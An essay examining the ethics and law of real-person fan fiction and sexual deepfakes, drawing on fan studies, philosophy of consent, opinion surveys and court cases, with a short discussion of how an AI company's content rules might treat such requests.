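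Writers also get more than arousal from these stories. Lothian and her co-authors, drawing on their own experience of slash communities on LiveJournal, say that shared sexual fantasies bring together people of many identities. O'Reilly suggests that a young woman who writes about two men can watch a sex scene without having to be in it, which may be a relief from being told how sexy and skilled she ought to be. In a post Balser describes, one Taskmaster writer called the celebrity a "shortcut" to readers who might relate to the story, and wanted those readers to feel that "there is nothing wrong with you".

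Fictional characters could serve much of the same purpose. Kyra, a podcaster who still writes fan fiction in her thirties, asked i-D why anyone would write erotica about random characters when they could use ones they already know and love. But people also know and love plenty of fictional characters. Familiarity makes a celebrity convenient to write about, but convenience is a weaker reason than necessity when the writer benefits and the subject bears any harm.

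### The criticism

The main criticism is that an explicit story uses someone sexually without their consent. *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* (Benn, 2025) makes this argument about images. Benn holds that people have a claim to be asked for consent because they are identifiable in a deepfake and because it is made from photographs of them, which gives them what she calls a material connection to it. Resemblance alone may not give them this claim. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a recognisable Winston Churchill. The ant has not depicted Churchill, because it has never seen him and has no intention of drawing him.

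A written story has no material connection to its subject's body, but its author, unlike the ant, means to depict that person. Benn leaves open whether intention would be enough for a synthetic picture that uses no photograph of the person. If it were, the same reasoning might extend to text, including every sex scene in a novel about a named politician. Her argument therefore offers only limited support for a ban on written sex scenes. The subject of such a scene can still reasonably resent it, and a considerate writer would take that seriously.

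Fans raise the same objection when they ask RPF writers, "What if someone did that to you?" In her 2005 essay, excerpted by Fanlore, Busse answers that most RPF writers wouldn't care and that it has already happened to some. Her answer shows that these writers accept for themselves what they do to others, but a singer who minds such stories never agreed to that standard.

Slash may also misrepresent its subject's sexuality. Fansplaining reports that some critics object to imagining a celebrity as queer when they are not. People rarely complain that a story imposes heterosexuality on someone, so this objection can suggest that being gay is shameful. It is more convincing when it covers every orientation. Even without a sex scene, a lesbian singer could fairly dislike a story in which she falls for a man, and an actor who hasn't come out might dread any story that makes people wonder about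 his sexuality.

Cummings is more concerned with power, and argues that RPF often uses sexuality to exert it over its subjects, whether or not the writer intends this. The author decides what the subject wants and enjoys, and the subject has no say. Cummings distinguishes hostile political erotica from fan stories that express affection. The difference matters because a writer who sets out to humiliate someone wrongs them in a way that an admirer does not. But affection doesn't give an admirer permission, and their explicit story may embarrass its subject just as much.

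Zoë Sprott, who studied fiction about the hosts of the web series BuzzFeed Unsolved, leaves the argument open. In a passage that Cummings quotes, she writes that RPF raises ethical questions "without providing answers". She describes some celebrities as instigators who invite fans into a queer, transgressive kind of play. Balser applies this idea to the Taskmaster hosts and thinks the ethical stakes are lower for their fans. That seems right for Alex Horne, but it gives little support to someone writing about an actor who has never joined in.

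### Consent inside the stories

Critics also worry that sexual RPF may teach readers to excuse coercion. Hedrick (2020), in *One Direction real person fiction on Wattpad.com*, analysed 24 of the most-read stories that pair a member of the band with a young woman, each with between 2.7 million and 114 million reads. Cummings discusses this work under self-insert fiction, in which the heroine stands in for the reader.

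Characters in these stories often asked for consent. Hedrick counted 91 times when one character expressed a wish for sexual activity and the other clearly agreed, and every story that described or alluded to sex had at least one such moment. But the stories contained 47 instances of nonconsensual activity, including unwanted kisses. Men assumed a woman's consent 23 times, while women assumed a man's only three times. Women's unease about sex often went unspoken, and the men ignored it. Some stories shifted blame from a man to the drugs he had taken, or to a woman for being drunk.

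The totals make this look more typical than it was, because about a third of the nonconsensual material came from one story, in which the band member is a violent ruler. Hedrick excluded the only slash story in the search results, so the findings don't cover slash. The study also did not measure what readers took from the stories. Some authors added notes saying that they did not condone their characters' violence.

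Popova closely read two explicit stories about footballers and argues that fans on the margins of sport used them to examine consent, vulnerability and the hierarchy among men. Two stories can't establish what is typical, but they show that writers can use explicit fiction to question coercion rather than excuse it.

The worry about readers would apply equally if the heroine's boyfriend were invented. Using a real singer's name adds a separate wrong, because the story may portray him as a rapist.

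### Squick

Squick, the fan word for distaste without moral condemnation, also has a history outside fandom. A Way with Words' *squick* gives an example from October 1991, when a member of the Usenet group alt.sex.bondage wrote that he was willing to do things that turned his partner on and didn't "squick" him. People in sadomasochistic communities needed a way to refuse an activity without insulting those who enjoyed it, because outsiders already insulted them often. The entry illustrates the distinction with the sentences "Bad porn squicks me. Rapists disgust me."

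Fanlore's *Squick* quotes a fan who contrasts "mpreg is gross" with "mpreg squicks me" (mpreg is the fan term for stories about male pregnancy). The first criticises the stories and, by extension, the people who like them, while the second describes only the speaker's reaction. Another fan says the word "squick" makes the reaction the reader's responsibility, not the writer's. Someone with a squick avoids the story and doesn't have to explain why.

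Fans don't always separate personal distaste from moral judgement. *When Real People Become Fictional* (Lantagne, 2016) reports that some enthusiastic readers of other fan fiction draw strict "squick" lines at RPF and also call it "creepy", which is a judgement on the people who write it. One fan quoted by Fanlore notes that anyone who admits to a taste and hears "EW!" will be hurt anyway. Other fans complained in 2016 that people had started to justify their dislikes on moral grounds, because accusing others of supporting abuse was the quickest way to shut down a pairing.

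Fans can also mistake a wrong for a squick. If an actor has asked fans to stop writing sex scenes about him, a writer who tells critics they are merely squicked ignores the actor's own objection, which isn't about taste.

### Distaste in a company's rules

A company can borrow part of this vocabulary. When a fan declines to edit a friend's story because it squicks her, she isn't accusing her friend of anything, and the friend finds another editor. Similarly, a company may not want its assistant to write erotica because of the customers it hopes to attract, and it can say that it doesn't offer this. It shouldn't tell a user who asked for a love scene between two actors that the request is abusive unless it is prepared to defend that claim.

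But a fan needn't explain a squick, since it limits only what that fan reads or writes, whereas a company that turns its distaste into a rule limits everyone who uses its product. The company should know which of its restrictions protect the people depicted and which reflect taste. A ban on explicit scenes about private people protects them, so it should apply regardless of users' preferences. A restriction based on taste could be a default that adults can change, much as AO3 readers filter out tags they dislike.

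Explicit fiction about celebrities is difficult to classify because many people find it distasteful and some of its subjects object to it. A company could reasonably refuse to write it on the grounds that its subjects have not consented, but it would then need to explain why bookshops and cinemas are allowed to sell much the same thing.

### Novels and films with sex scenes

Living people appear in sex scenes in mainstream work too. In The Social Network, the characters of Mark Zuckerberg and his co-founder Eduardo Saverin have simultaneous encounters with groupies in adjoining toilet stalls. Curtis Sittenfeld's Rodham has sex scenes featuring Hillary Clinton. When The Crown included a sexual moment between Elizabeth II and Prince Philip, both then alive, Cummings cites a headline about whether the Queen knew. Four years later, Vogue asked why the series didn't have more sex.

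Explicitness only partly explains why people react differently to these works and to fan fiction. Graphic fan stories may well dwell on sex for longer than a film would. But ten of the 24 stories in Hedrick's sample had nothing beyond kissing, and another five stopped before the sex or just as it began. Those fifteen stories were less sexual than The Social Network, yet many people would find them stranger.

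Intent is a better explanation. A film-maker can say that a sex scene reveals something about ambition or loneliness, while some fan stories exist mainly to arouse. But this difference doesn't neatly separate films from fan fiction. Popova's football stories had serious themes, and Blonde, the 2022 film about Marilyn Monroe, drew scrutiny as possible exploitation despite its artistic ambitions. Monroe was long dead, but that didn't settle whether the film exploited her.

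Prestige seems to explain much of the rest. Cummings suggests that the difference in status between film-makers and fans helps determine whose work people find acceptable. New Statesman (2014) reported that After, an erotic Wattpad story about Harry Styles, won its author a major book deal that year. The published novels renamed him, but the deal did not make the original story any kinder to him. A film's prestige doesn't justify a sex scene either. A cinema release makes money from its subject and is far more likely to reach his family than a locked story on AO3.

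Names also matter. Sittenfeld has speculated that readers were more comfortable with her earlier novel American Wife, which is based on Laura Bush's life but renames her, because sex scenes about a named person are awkward to read. Readers can still recognise Bush, so the new name may spare them more embarrassment than it spares her. This discomfort is closer to a squick than to a moral objection.

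The best justification for a novel like Rodham is that it makes a point about powerful people and their public lives. The same justification applies equally to a thoughtful story on AO3, but not to every sex scene in a prize-winning novel.

### One story in four versions

Suppose a fan writes about two male actors in their forties who star together in a hospital drama. Neither has ever commented on fan fiction. In the romance version, they fall in love during a long shoot and finally kiss. The story invents their feelings and perhaps their orientation, though it contains no sex and so doesn't use either man sexually. If one of them is married, the story may also hurt his wife.

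In the next version, the men go to a hotel room and the story ends as the door closes. Readers know that the characters sleep together, so anyone who mistook the story for gossip would believe the real men had an affair, not just that they kissed. The argument about sexual use becomes only slightly stronger, because the writer doesn't describe the sex.

The explicit version includes the sex that the earlier version left behind a closed door. The risk of a false rumour hardly changes, but the objection about sexual use now applies in full, because the story offers the actors' imagined bodies and responses for readers' pleasure. An actor who would laugh off the romance might find this humiliating, and if he asked fans to stop, his request should carry more weight. How the characters treat each other's consent also matters more. But the writer's interest in exploring sexuality is stronger too,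 since the sex may be what she wanted to write about.

Finally, she keeps the explicit scene but replaces the actors with herself and a man from her evening class, an adult whom she names. The scene is no more explicit, and fantasising about him is still ordinary, but most of the defence no longer applies. He is a private person, so the realistic details come from watching him in class, and the most likely readers are people who know him. If he found the story, he would have to decide whether to stay in the class with her.

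Even a non-explicit romance would be troubling if a user wrote it about a classmate and passed it around the class. It would probably do more harm than an explicit story about actors, though a rule based only on explicitness would allow the romance and forbid the story about the actors. An assistant has good reason to refuse to write an explicit scene about the classmate even if the user promises to keep it private, because a single forwarded message could expose it to everyone he studies with.

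## Why a photorealistic image differs from a story

Besides writing stories about real people, fans draw them and make manips, which are photographs altered to show a scene that never happened. According to Fanlore's *Manip*, manips often put film and television characters into situations outside canon, and fans use them as story covers, banners and illustrations.

A slash manip, which puts an actor's face on a pornographic performer's body, is the type of fan work closest to a sexual deepfake. Popova's *Reading out of context* compares slash manips with RPF, deepfakes and stolen private photographs. Manip makers usually do more than swap a face. They may add clothes, sweat or bruises, rebuild the background to match the actor's series, and put the character's name in the title. Some attach a short story. These additions present the figure as the character rather than the actor.

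When slash upset the actors in Blake's 7, fans told them it was about the characters, not the actors. That defence is weaker for a photo manipulation, or manip, because it contains the actor's actual face, whereas a writer can describe a character without mentioning the actor. Popova accepts that some viewers of a manip won't see the character at all. For a manip of two singers, fans can't appeal to fictional characters, only to the singers' personas.

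Communities that share slash manips label them as manips. Little is documented about how fans judge nude manips, or how they view AI images of actors and idols in 2025 and 2026. *This is a deepfake!* (Li and Pang, 2025) examines a related problem, fans' growing difficulty in telling genuine footage of a celebrity from fabricated footage. The clearest written rule is still AO3's ban on photorealistic illustrations for stories with underage sexual content.

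### Deepfake makers use labels too

After Reddit and Pornhub banned pornographic deepfakes in 2018, Popova studied two sites where the makers had regrouped. One was a dedicated site with about 2,000 videos, and its name and banner identified them as deepfakes. About a quarter of the entries named the pornographic performer, and some of the busiest makers put the word "fake" in the picture itself. The other was a discussion forum whose members stored their videos on an ordinary amateur pornography site. They often titled a video with the celebrity's name on the forum, but preferred titles like "Not Emma Watson" on the public site.

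Popova concludes that these makers, like RPF writers, tried to label their work and keep it among people who understood it. They didn't entirely succeed, since one video had reached the "most popular" list on the public site's front page. The study covers two small sites in the early days of the technology, so it provides little evidence about people who make such videos to humiliate someone they know.

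The deepfakes Popova studied had their own version of RPF's disclaimers and fourth wall, which is a problem for anyone who defends RPF mainly on those grounds. Popova finds that RPF writers give the celebrity an inner life, while deepfake makers cut almost everything except the sex and usually keep the performer's own voice. But that is a difference in how people use the two media. Many people would still think a tender deepfake was worse than a story that gave the celebrity no inner life.

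### The pervert's dilemma

Carl Öhman called his question about private deepfakes the "pervert's dilemma" in a 2020 paper, and set it out as three claims:

- Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their explicit consent is wrong.
- Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their explicit consent is normally acceptable.
- If the person can never find out about the video and nobody can pass it on, no morally relevant difference separates it from a fantasy.

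Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true. Öhman rejects the obvious ways to resolve the conflict. The extra work a deepfake may take can't explain the moral difference, because putting a lot of work into a fantasy would not make it wrong. Nor can the fact that a video is easier to share, because the third claim assumes that nobody can share this one.

Fans disagreed about fantasies long before deepfakes existed. Fanlore quotes a Star Trek fan who wrote in 1987 that fantasising about fictional characters was harmless but that fantasising about real people "may be hurtful in many ways". It also quotes a fan who wrote in 1993 that everyone had the right to fantasise and write as they pleased, though she thought showing the results to the celebrity was tasteless. The 1987 fan would reject Öhman's second claim, that fantasising about real people is permissible, while the 1993 fan extended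 it to writing stories about them.

Öhman's own answer is that deepfakes belong to a practice that degrades women. He thinks the hidden video is no worse than a fantasy when considered alone, and differs from one only when we take the surrounding society into account. The practice becomes harmful through many videos together. Fantasising is not a practice of that kind, since nearly everybody does it. He thinks the role of deepfakes in degrading women also explains why one of the actress Jennifer Lawrence seems worse than one of George W. Bush.

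Under this answer, the first claim no longer holds for any one hidden video, only for the practice as a whole. The answer also provides little reason to object when a woman makes an explicit manip of two male actors for her friends, even if both men would hate it. Benn objects that arguments of this kind explain the harm to women in general but leave out the person in the video. Her own argument is based on that person's consent and the use of their photographs.

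Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call the wrong "virtual domination". Reddit users ordered videos of a chosen actress in a chosen sex act, which Rini and Cohen argue turns a real woman into a digital toy with no will of her own. They add that the pornographic performer whose body appears under her face has not agreed to it either. This describes the forums well, but it doesn't fully resolve the dilemma, because people in a fantasy or a story also do whatever its creator wants. Cummings made much the same complaint about power in RPF.

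In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) argues that the problem with deepfakes is their use of a person's face and voice. Other people recognise us by our faces and voices, which are also closely tied to our sense of who we are. She argues that people therefore have a right not to appear in realistic digital footage that shows them in ways they would object to. She also considers whether the viewer is deceived and what the maker intended, but gives most weight to the will of the person shown. She doesn't think believability alone makes deepfakes wrong, because novels, films and video games also contain believable fictions.

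Her account distinguishes a deepfake from a fantasy because a fantasy contains no recording of anyone. Her argument is weaker when nobody else ever sees the video, since part of her concern is how other people come to see the person. *Deepfakes at face value* addresses this case by arguing that people have a legitimate interest in deciding how others may use their image. A deepfake can override that authority even if it causes no harm.

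Harris (2021), in *Video on demand*, proposes a partial, psychological answer. Someone who makes a deepfake knows that it is false, but watching it may still strengthen a mental association between the real person and the scene. If video does this more powerfully than imagination, the private video is worse than the fantasy. Harris supposes that video has this stronger effect but does not show it. Even if it does, video and stories differ only in degree. The hockey fans in Popova's earlier study also knew their stories were invented, yet the stories affected how they saw Patrick Kane.

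The philosopher Räsänen (2026) argues in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* that people who accept online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. Appealing to consent doesn't fully answer this argument. Consent explains why a performer who sells her own videos isn't wronged, but not why a forged sex scene is worse than a forged speech, since the subject consented to neither. A better reply is that a wrong is more serious when it concerns something the person minds more about, and most people mind a forged sex scene a great deal. They can hold that view without thinking that sex work is shameful.

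De Ruiter and Benn are the most useful of these writers for comparing images with text, because both identify something a deepfake contains that a story doesn't.

### The same scene in three media

Suppose three fans depict Ines Marlow, the hypothetical singer, in the same sex scene. One makes a pencil drawing. Another makes a photorealistic video with the word "fake" in the corner. The third writes a very realistic story, set in a hotel where Marlow really stayed and accurate down to the scar on her hand. None of the fans has asked her. The video might be worse in at least five ways.

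Nobody would take the drawing as proof that the scene happened. A reader might believe the story if someone presented it as a leaked diary, but text can't show that anything happened. The video looks like a recording, and viewers can tell it isn't one only from its label. A label that everyone noticed would solve the problem of deception, but deception isn't the only problem.

In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of US adults to judge deepfakes made without consent. Participants considered the pornographic ones extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for their makers. Labelling deepfakes as fictional made the non-pornographic ones seem substantially less wrong, as did leaving out defamatory conduct such as illegal drug use, but the label made no such difference for pornographic ones. People apparently object to a fake speech mainly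 because it is a lie, but have some further objection to a fake sex video.

Experiments also cast doubt on the idea that people believe video more than text. PoliSciData summarises one with a representative sample in which up to half the participants found political deepfakes credible. The same misinformation was just as credible when presented as a text headline or an audio recording. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish study in which a student invented damaging stories about politicians and presented them as text, audio or video. The videos fooled some people but were not clearly more convincing than text.

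In another online experiment, 332 Americans read or watched first-person accounts by Albert Einstein or Marie Curie. The videos used deepfakes of the two scientists. Participants judged the written accounts truer, both immediately and a week later. But in an earlier experiment with three false news stories, participants found video more credible. Realism may matter less than one would expect because, as Harris suggests, people also judge a video by who supplied it. They may doubt a flawless clip from an anonymous account but accept a poor one from a source they trust.

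None of these experiments used sexual images, and women who have appeared in fake sexual videos do fear that others will believe the videos are real. de Ruiter quotes a woman called Kate, who found the video of herself "so horribly believable". She thought an edited still could be obviously unreal, but in the video she saw her own face moving and reacting.

A fake can also hurt someone when nobody believes it. Rini and Cohen retell a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. Johnson knows nobody will believe it and just wants to make the man deny it. They argue that being forced into such a denial is itself a harm, even if everyone accepts the denial. A deepfake may make it harder to stay silent, but words and genuine footage can also force people to respond. Johnson's rumour was only words, and the members of One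 Direction had to deny a relationship that fans had inferred from genuine clips.

**Using the person's face and body.** The clearest difference between the story and the video is that the writer used Marlow's name and some facts about her, while the video maker used recordings of her face. The label doesn't change that. The body usually belongs to another woman, so calling it "her actual body" is often wrong, though viewers see it as hers.

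The drawing falls somewhere between the two. It shows Marlow's likeness, and the artist probably worked from photographs, but every line is the artist's own. Benn argues that there is no sharp boundary between a photograph and an altered one. A filtered photograph is still a picture of someone, although using a single pixel of it for a skin tone probably gives that person little claim over the new image. By that reasoning, a photograph of Marlow run through a pencil-sketch filter is closer to the deepfake than to the drawing it resembles. Benn would also give Marlow some claim over a sexual drawing in which people can recognise her.

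An AI image generator complicates this, because the user may type only a name and never handle a photograph. If the model learned Marlow's face from pictures of her, the image still depends on real photographs, although the user can't say which ones. An account based on the use of someone's face should therefore cover these images too. Otherwise a user could avoid the objection by typing a name instead of supplying a photograph.

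**The experience of seeing.** Photographs make many people feel close to the person in them. Benn cites the poet Elizabeth Barrett Browning, who valued "the sense of nearness" in early photographs as well as the likeness. The critic Susan Sontag thought people would prefer a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to a magnificent painting of him. The labelled video can produce this feeling of closeness even in a viewer who knows it is false. The drawing offers a likeness without the closeness. Readers of the story picture Marlow themselves, so what they see comes partly from their own imagination, as it does in a fantasy.

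Some evidence suggests that footage affects people even when they know it is fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. Deepfakes reduced support for the politicians in them even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. This fits Harris's theory. However, opinions of a politician differ from the associations that a sex video might create, and fiction can affect its readers too. The result is a better argument against relying on labels than for treating video as unique.

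**Spread out of context.** The drawing is obviously a drawing wherever it ends up. The story takes time to read, and a whole page of it is recognisable as fiction, even if a single line is not. A viewer can take in the video within seconds without knowing the language, and someone can crop out the word "fake". Popova describes a similar problem with staged pornography. After a clip from a fantasy site appeared on Pornhub, viewers speculated about whether it was authentic.

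In 2018 a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread widely over WhatsApp. People harassed her online and in person, and some sent messages asking what she charged for sex. A written story about her might have been just as cruel, but strangers probably wouldn't have shared it so quickly.

**Effort.** The pencil drawing takes skill, and the story takes hours if a person writes it. Deepfakes once took some technical knowledge, but *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites research by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell that found many models for making sexual images of real people on public model-sharing sites. Öhman seems right that effort has no moral weight of its own. A painter who spends a month on a cruel portrait is no better than someone who makes one in a minute. Effort matters because it limits how many people make such material and how many victims they target.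 AI has removed much of that limit for both images and text, so low effort can't justify treating one worse than the other.

The main objection to the labelled video is therefore that it uses Marlow's face. The way people experience footage and how easily it spreads add to the objection, and labels do little about any of these. The risk with the very realistic story is different, since its accurate details could lead readers to mistake it for a report, and a label helps with that. A company that applies the same remedy to both media will probably protect people poorly in at least one of them.

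### What people say about making and sharing

Synthetic intimate images are photorealistic nude or sexual images of real people, made without their consent. In 2024 Brigham and colleagues asked people in the United States about them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* reports that they found strong opposition to both making and sharing the images, especially when the images showed sexual acts. Opinions varied with the respondent's gender, relationship to the person making the image, and views on sexual consent. Öhman had claimed that most people would condemn even a deepfake nobody could share, but admitted he had no data for this. The opposition to making the images gives his claim some support, though a respondent who objects to making one may well assume that it will be shared.

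Dolan (2022), in *New research links deepfake pornography to psychopathic tendencies*, reports that participants in two studies, of 290 and 364 people, perceived less harm when the victim was a celebrity or a man. The studies varied who the victim was and whether the maker shared the image or kept it for his own gratification. Fans are similarly more tolerant of stories about stars than of stories about classmates. But their best reasons don't transfer well to photorealistic images, because a pop star's face is still her own even if her persona belongs partly to the public.

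In the most recent large opinion survey, 84% of Americans agreed that people should be protected from unauthorised use of their voice and visual likeness, according to Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025). Ipsos conducted the poll, and support was high across the political spectrum. The statement covered advertising and parody as well as pornography, so the result can't show how strongly people feel about sexual images in particular.

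Umbach and colleagues surveyed 16,000 people in ten countries about their own experience of image-based sexual abuse. The survey ran online in mid-2023 with respondents from YouGov's panels, and it covered taking, creating or sharing intimate images without consent, as well as threats to share them (*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, 2025). *Traces of Abuse* (2026) reports that 22.6% of respondents had experienced some form of this abuse. The figure was 33% among people under 35 and 38.5% among LGBTQ+ respondents.

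Those figures are mostly about genuine photographs. Altered images were the least common form of abuse that respondents reported. The survey is a poor guide to how common synthetic images are in 2026, because it took place before image generators were as capable and widely available as they are now, and because people can't report fakes they haven't discovered. It does show that anyone who makes a synthetic image is adding to a kind of abuse that many people have already suffered.

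### Comparing text and images directly

No published survey appears to have asked people to judge both a sexual story and a sexual deepfake about the same person. The experiments on politicians and scientists compare how credible the two media are, not how wrong or hurtful they are. The closest evidence comes from Kugler and Pace, who report that people see more harm in a defamatory deepfake than in a defamatory written story. But defamation depends on a damaging falsehood, and their results on labels suggest that people also object to sexual deepfakes for other reasons.

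The claim that the public considers sexual images much worse than sexual stories is a reasonable guess, but no one has tested it directly. A test would be simple to design. Researchers could describe the same scene to different groups as a story, a drawing or a photorealistic video, and vary whether it carried a label, whether the maker shared it, and whether the subject was a singer or a classmate. They could also ask people to imagine themselves as the subject, since a reader who finds RPF harmless may feel differently about appearing in it.

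South Koreans debated both media in January 2021, when one petition called on the government to act against sexual fiction about male idols, some of them minors, and another called for action against deepfakes of female celebrities. The petitions can't show which medium people thought was worse, because people could sign both and may have been responding to the age or sex of the victims. But those who signed the first petition clearly did not think that sexual material was harmless because it was written down. They had a good case where the idols were under eighteen, and none of the differences between a story and a video weakens it.

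## What the law allows in words and forbids in images

Neither the United States nor Britain has a law specifically against RPF. A subject who objects to a story has to use a law written for something else, such as advertising, false accusations, threats or obscenity, and the complaint usually fits badly. For photorealistic sexual images, by contrast, several countries have passed specific laws since 2020.

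### Names, advertising and privacy

In many American states, a right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. Lantagne traces it mainly to a 1977 Supreme Court case in which a local news crew filmed a human cannonball's entire act and the station broadcast it. The Court held that a state could make the station pay, because free broadcasts threatened the performer's living. The right protects a celebrity's income rather than their feelings, and is usually used against adverts that show a celebrity's face without permission. Courts don't treat a novel or film as an advert merely because it is sold.

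When a celebrity sues over a creative work, some courts, especially in California, ask whether the work transforms the person or whether the likeness is its "very sum and substance". A realistic portrait of the Three Stooges failed this test. A comic book that turned two singers, the Winter brothers, into half-human, half-worm villains passed. A video game that showed the band No Doubt performing rock songs failed because the band does that in real life. Lantagne concludes that fan stories are safe because they are so heavily fictionalized. A story that sends Mark Zuckerberg to fight zombies, for example, transforms him a great deal.

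The test protects stories that recast real people as zombies or baristas much better than it protects the rest of RPF. A story in which two actors fall in love on the set of a series they really made changes little except their feelings. More careful research into the shoot would weaken the author's protection under the test.

A later California case removes much of that worry. The actress Olivia de Havilland sued over Feud, a television series about Bette Davis and Joan Crawford in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her for less than 17 of its 392 minutes. Her expert valued this use at $1.38 million to $2.1 million. The trial court found the portrayal realistic and therefore not transformative. *feud lawsuit foiled but questions about transformativeness remain* (2018) reports that the appeal court reversed because the same reasoning would allow suits over every book, film and play that portrayed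 a real person accurately. But de Havilland was famous and the series was a drama about film history, so the case doesn't settle how a court would treat an explicit story about someone unknown.

American writers don't need to change their subjects' names to avoid a publicity claim, either. Cummings repeats Lantagne's example of an archbishop who lost a case over a novel that named him and had him plot an assassination. The fans who renamed Led Zeppelin's musicians were being discreet rather than complying with the law.

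Privacy law gives celebrities little more help. It mainly protects private facts, and a writer who works from interviews and invents the rest discloses none. Lantagne points out that a film about a real marriage exposes far more private facts than this kind of fiction does. She is right about the law, but a celebrity may object to the invented parts themselves.

English law has no general right of publicity. A singer can sue a shop whose T-shirts falsely suggest that she endorsed them, but a story on AO3 doesn't suggest that she endorsed anything.

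### Stories that readers might believe

Defamation law applies to fiction when readers could take it as a statement of fact about a real person. The best-known American example is Pring v. Penthouse, which a federal appeals court decided in 1982. Penthouse had published a story about a beauty pageant contestant whose sexual talents made men levitate, once on national television. A real contestant sued, saying the character resembled her. A jury sided with her, but the appeals court overturned the verdict because no reader could have believed the events the story described.

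The court asked whether readers could reasonably understand the passages, in context, as describing actual facts about the woman, not whether the magazine had called the story fiction or humour. A label is therefore part of the context but doesn't guarantee protection. The Penthouse story was also an easy case because it described levitation, which is impossible, while a story about an affair with a guitarist could be true. On AO3, the tags and surrounding stories would help the author defend a believable romance. The same text on a gossip forum might be defamatory if it damaged the singer's reputation.

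Public figures in the United States must also prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A fan writer knows her story is false, but Lantagne argues that actual malice requires presenting it as true. Private people usually have less to prove. English law doesn't require any claimant to prove actual malice, but the Defamation Act 2013 requires them to show serious harm to their reputation.

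Netflix's *Baby Reindeer* presented its story as true. Its creator, Richard Gadd, played a version of himself, and viewers soon identified Fiona Harvey, a Scottish law graduate, as the apparent model for his stalker, Martha. In the series, Martha is a convicted stalker who goes to prison for five years. According to The A.V. Club's *Netflix still trying, failing to make its Baby Reindeer lawsuit go away*, Harvey has reportedly never been convicted of stalking, and Netflix executives eventually said that the person in question had instead been subject to a court order. Harvey sued Netflix in California in June 2024.

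The first episode opened with the words "This is a true story", while Gadd's earlier stage play was presented only as based on one. Each episode ended with a notice that the series was fictionalised for dramatic purposes. MLRC's *Defamation Lawsuit against Baby Reindeer Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025) reports that the court gave the opening words more weight than the closing notice. CNN (2024) adds that the judge let Harvey's defamation and emotional distress claims continue but dismissed her publicity and negligence claims.

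Netflix appealed, which stopped a trial planned for May 2025. In October 2026 the appeals court said it lacked jurisdiction and told Netflix to withdraw the appeal or explain why the court should hear it. The following month Harvey filed a complaint 20 pages longer than the first, according to *‘Baby Reindeer’ Defamation Suit Reopens After Martha Inspiration Amends Complaint* (Patton, 2026). It alleges that Netflix knew the story was fictional. It also asks the court to revive some of the dismissed claims, according to Law360's *Netflix Faces Revamped 'Baby Reindeer' Defamation Suit*. C21Media's *US judge sets May trial date for $150m Baby Reindeer defamation case* reports that a jury will hear the case in May 2027.

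No court has yet decided whether Netflix defamed Harvey. The rulings so far only allow her claim to continue, but they already undermine two common assumptions about fiction: that a new name protects the author and that a disclaimer anywhere in the work is enough. Unlike Netflix, most RPF writers use the real name and say at the start that the story is invented, which is probably safer.

### A classmate and a pop group

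Violent sexual stories about real people have caused the most legal difficulty. In January 1995 Jake Baker, a student at the University of Michigan, posted a story to the Usenet group alt.sex.stories describing the torture, rape and murder of a young woman, to whom he gave a classmate's name. Someone alerted the university, and Baker admitted writing it. Investigators then found a second story with the classmate's real name and address, and private emails in which Baker and a man calling himself Arthur Gonda discussed abducting and hurting women and girls.

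Police arrested Baker in February on a complaint that quoted the posted story, and he spent about a month in custody. But the final charges, under a federal law against sending threats across state or national borders, relied only on the emails. Judge Avern Cohn of the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed them in June in *United States of America v. Jake Baker and Arthur Gonda*, finding that the emails expressed desires but no definite intention to act immediately. He called the story "a rather savage and tasteless piece of fiction" and thought the university should have treated the matter as a disciplinary case.

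The appeals court agreed with the result but gave a different reason. Under the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), named after Baker's legal surname, a message is a threat only if a reasonable person would see it as both a serious expression of intent to cause harm and an attempt to achieve something through intimidation. Baker and Gonda were trying to become friends through shared fantasies, so their emails weren't threats. The court didn't decide whether the First Amendment protected the emails.

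The case therefore gives little support to the claim that a writer may put a classmate in a story like Baker's. Neither court had to rule on the story, because prosecutors had dropped it from the charges and the classmate wasn't suing. Judge Krupansky, who dissented in the Sixth Circuit, was the only appeal judge to say much about her. A university investigator had noted that she was "controlling herself with great difficulty", and staff recommended counselling. Krupansky argued that anyone who posts such a story can foresee that its subject will hear about it. In 2023 the Supreme Court changed the law on threats, holding that prosecutors must show the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would find the words threatening.

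Britain's nearest equivalent is the case of Darryn Walker, a civil servant from South Shields who wrote a 7,300-word story in which the narrator kidnaps, sexually tortures and murders the five members of the pop group Girls Aloud. The Internet Watch Foundation, which looks for images of child abuse online, reported the story to the police, who arrested him in February 2008. Prosecutors charged him under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. Hughes (2009), in *Blogger who wrote about killing Girls Aloud cleared*, describes this as the Act's first use against writing on the internet. Police had reportedly given up prosecuting written material after a case over the book *Inside Linda Lovelace* failed in 1976.

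The prosecution was mainly concerned that young fans searching for the group might find the story. A defence expert reported that only someone looking for that kind of material was likely to find it. Prosecutors couldn't rebut this, so on 29 June 2009 they offered no evidence. The judge entered a verdict of not guilty, but Walker had already lost his job. Out-Law's *Prosecutors drop 'freedom threatening' Girls Aloud obscenity blog case* quotes Walker's lawyer as saying that his client had written an "adult celebrity parody" for like-minded readers.

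No court ruled on whether the story was obscene, so a similar one that fans could easily find might still lead to a prosecution. The singers' wishes hardly mattered, because obscenity law protects readers, and the prosecution was worried about the group's fans. Walker escaped conviction partly because his story was hard to find, and fans hope the fourth wall will keep their stories hard to find too. But an obscure story about a classmate is still dangerous if one reader knows her, as Baker's showed.

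### The laws on sexual images

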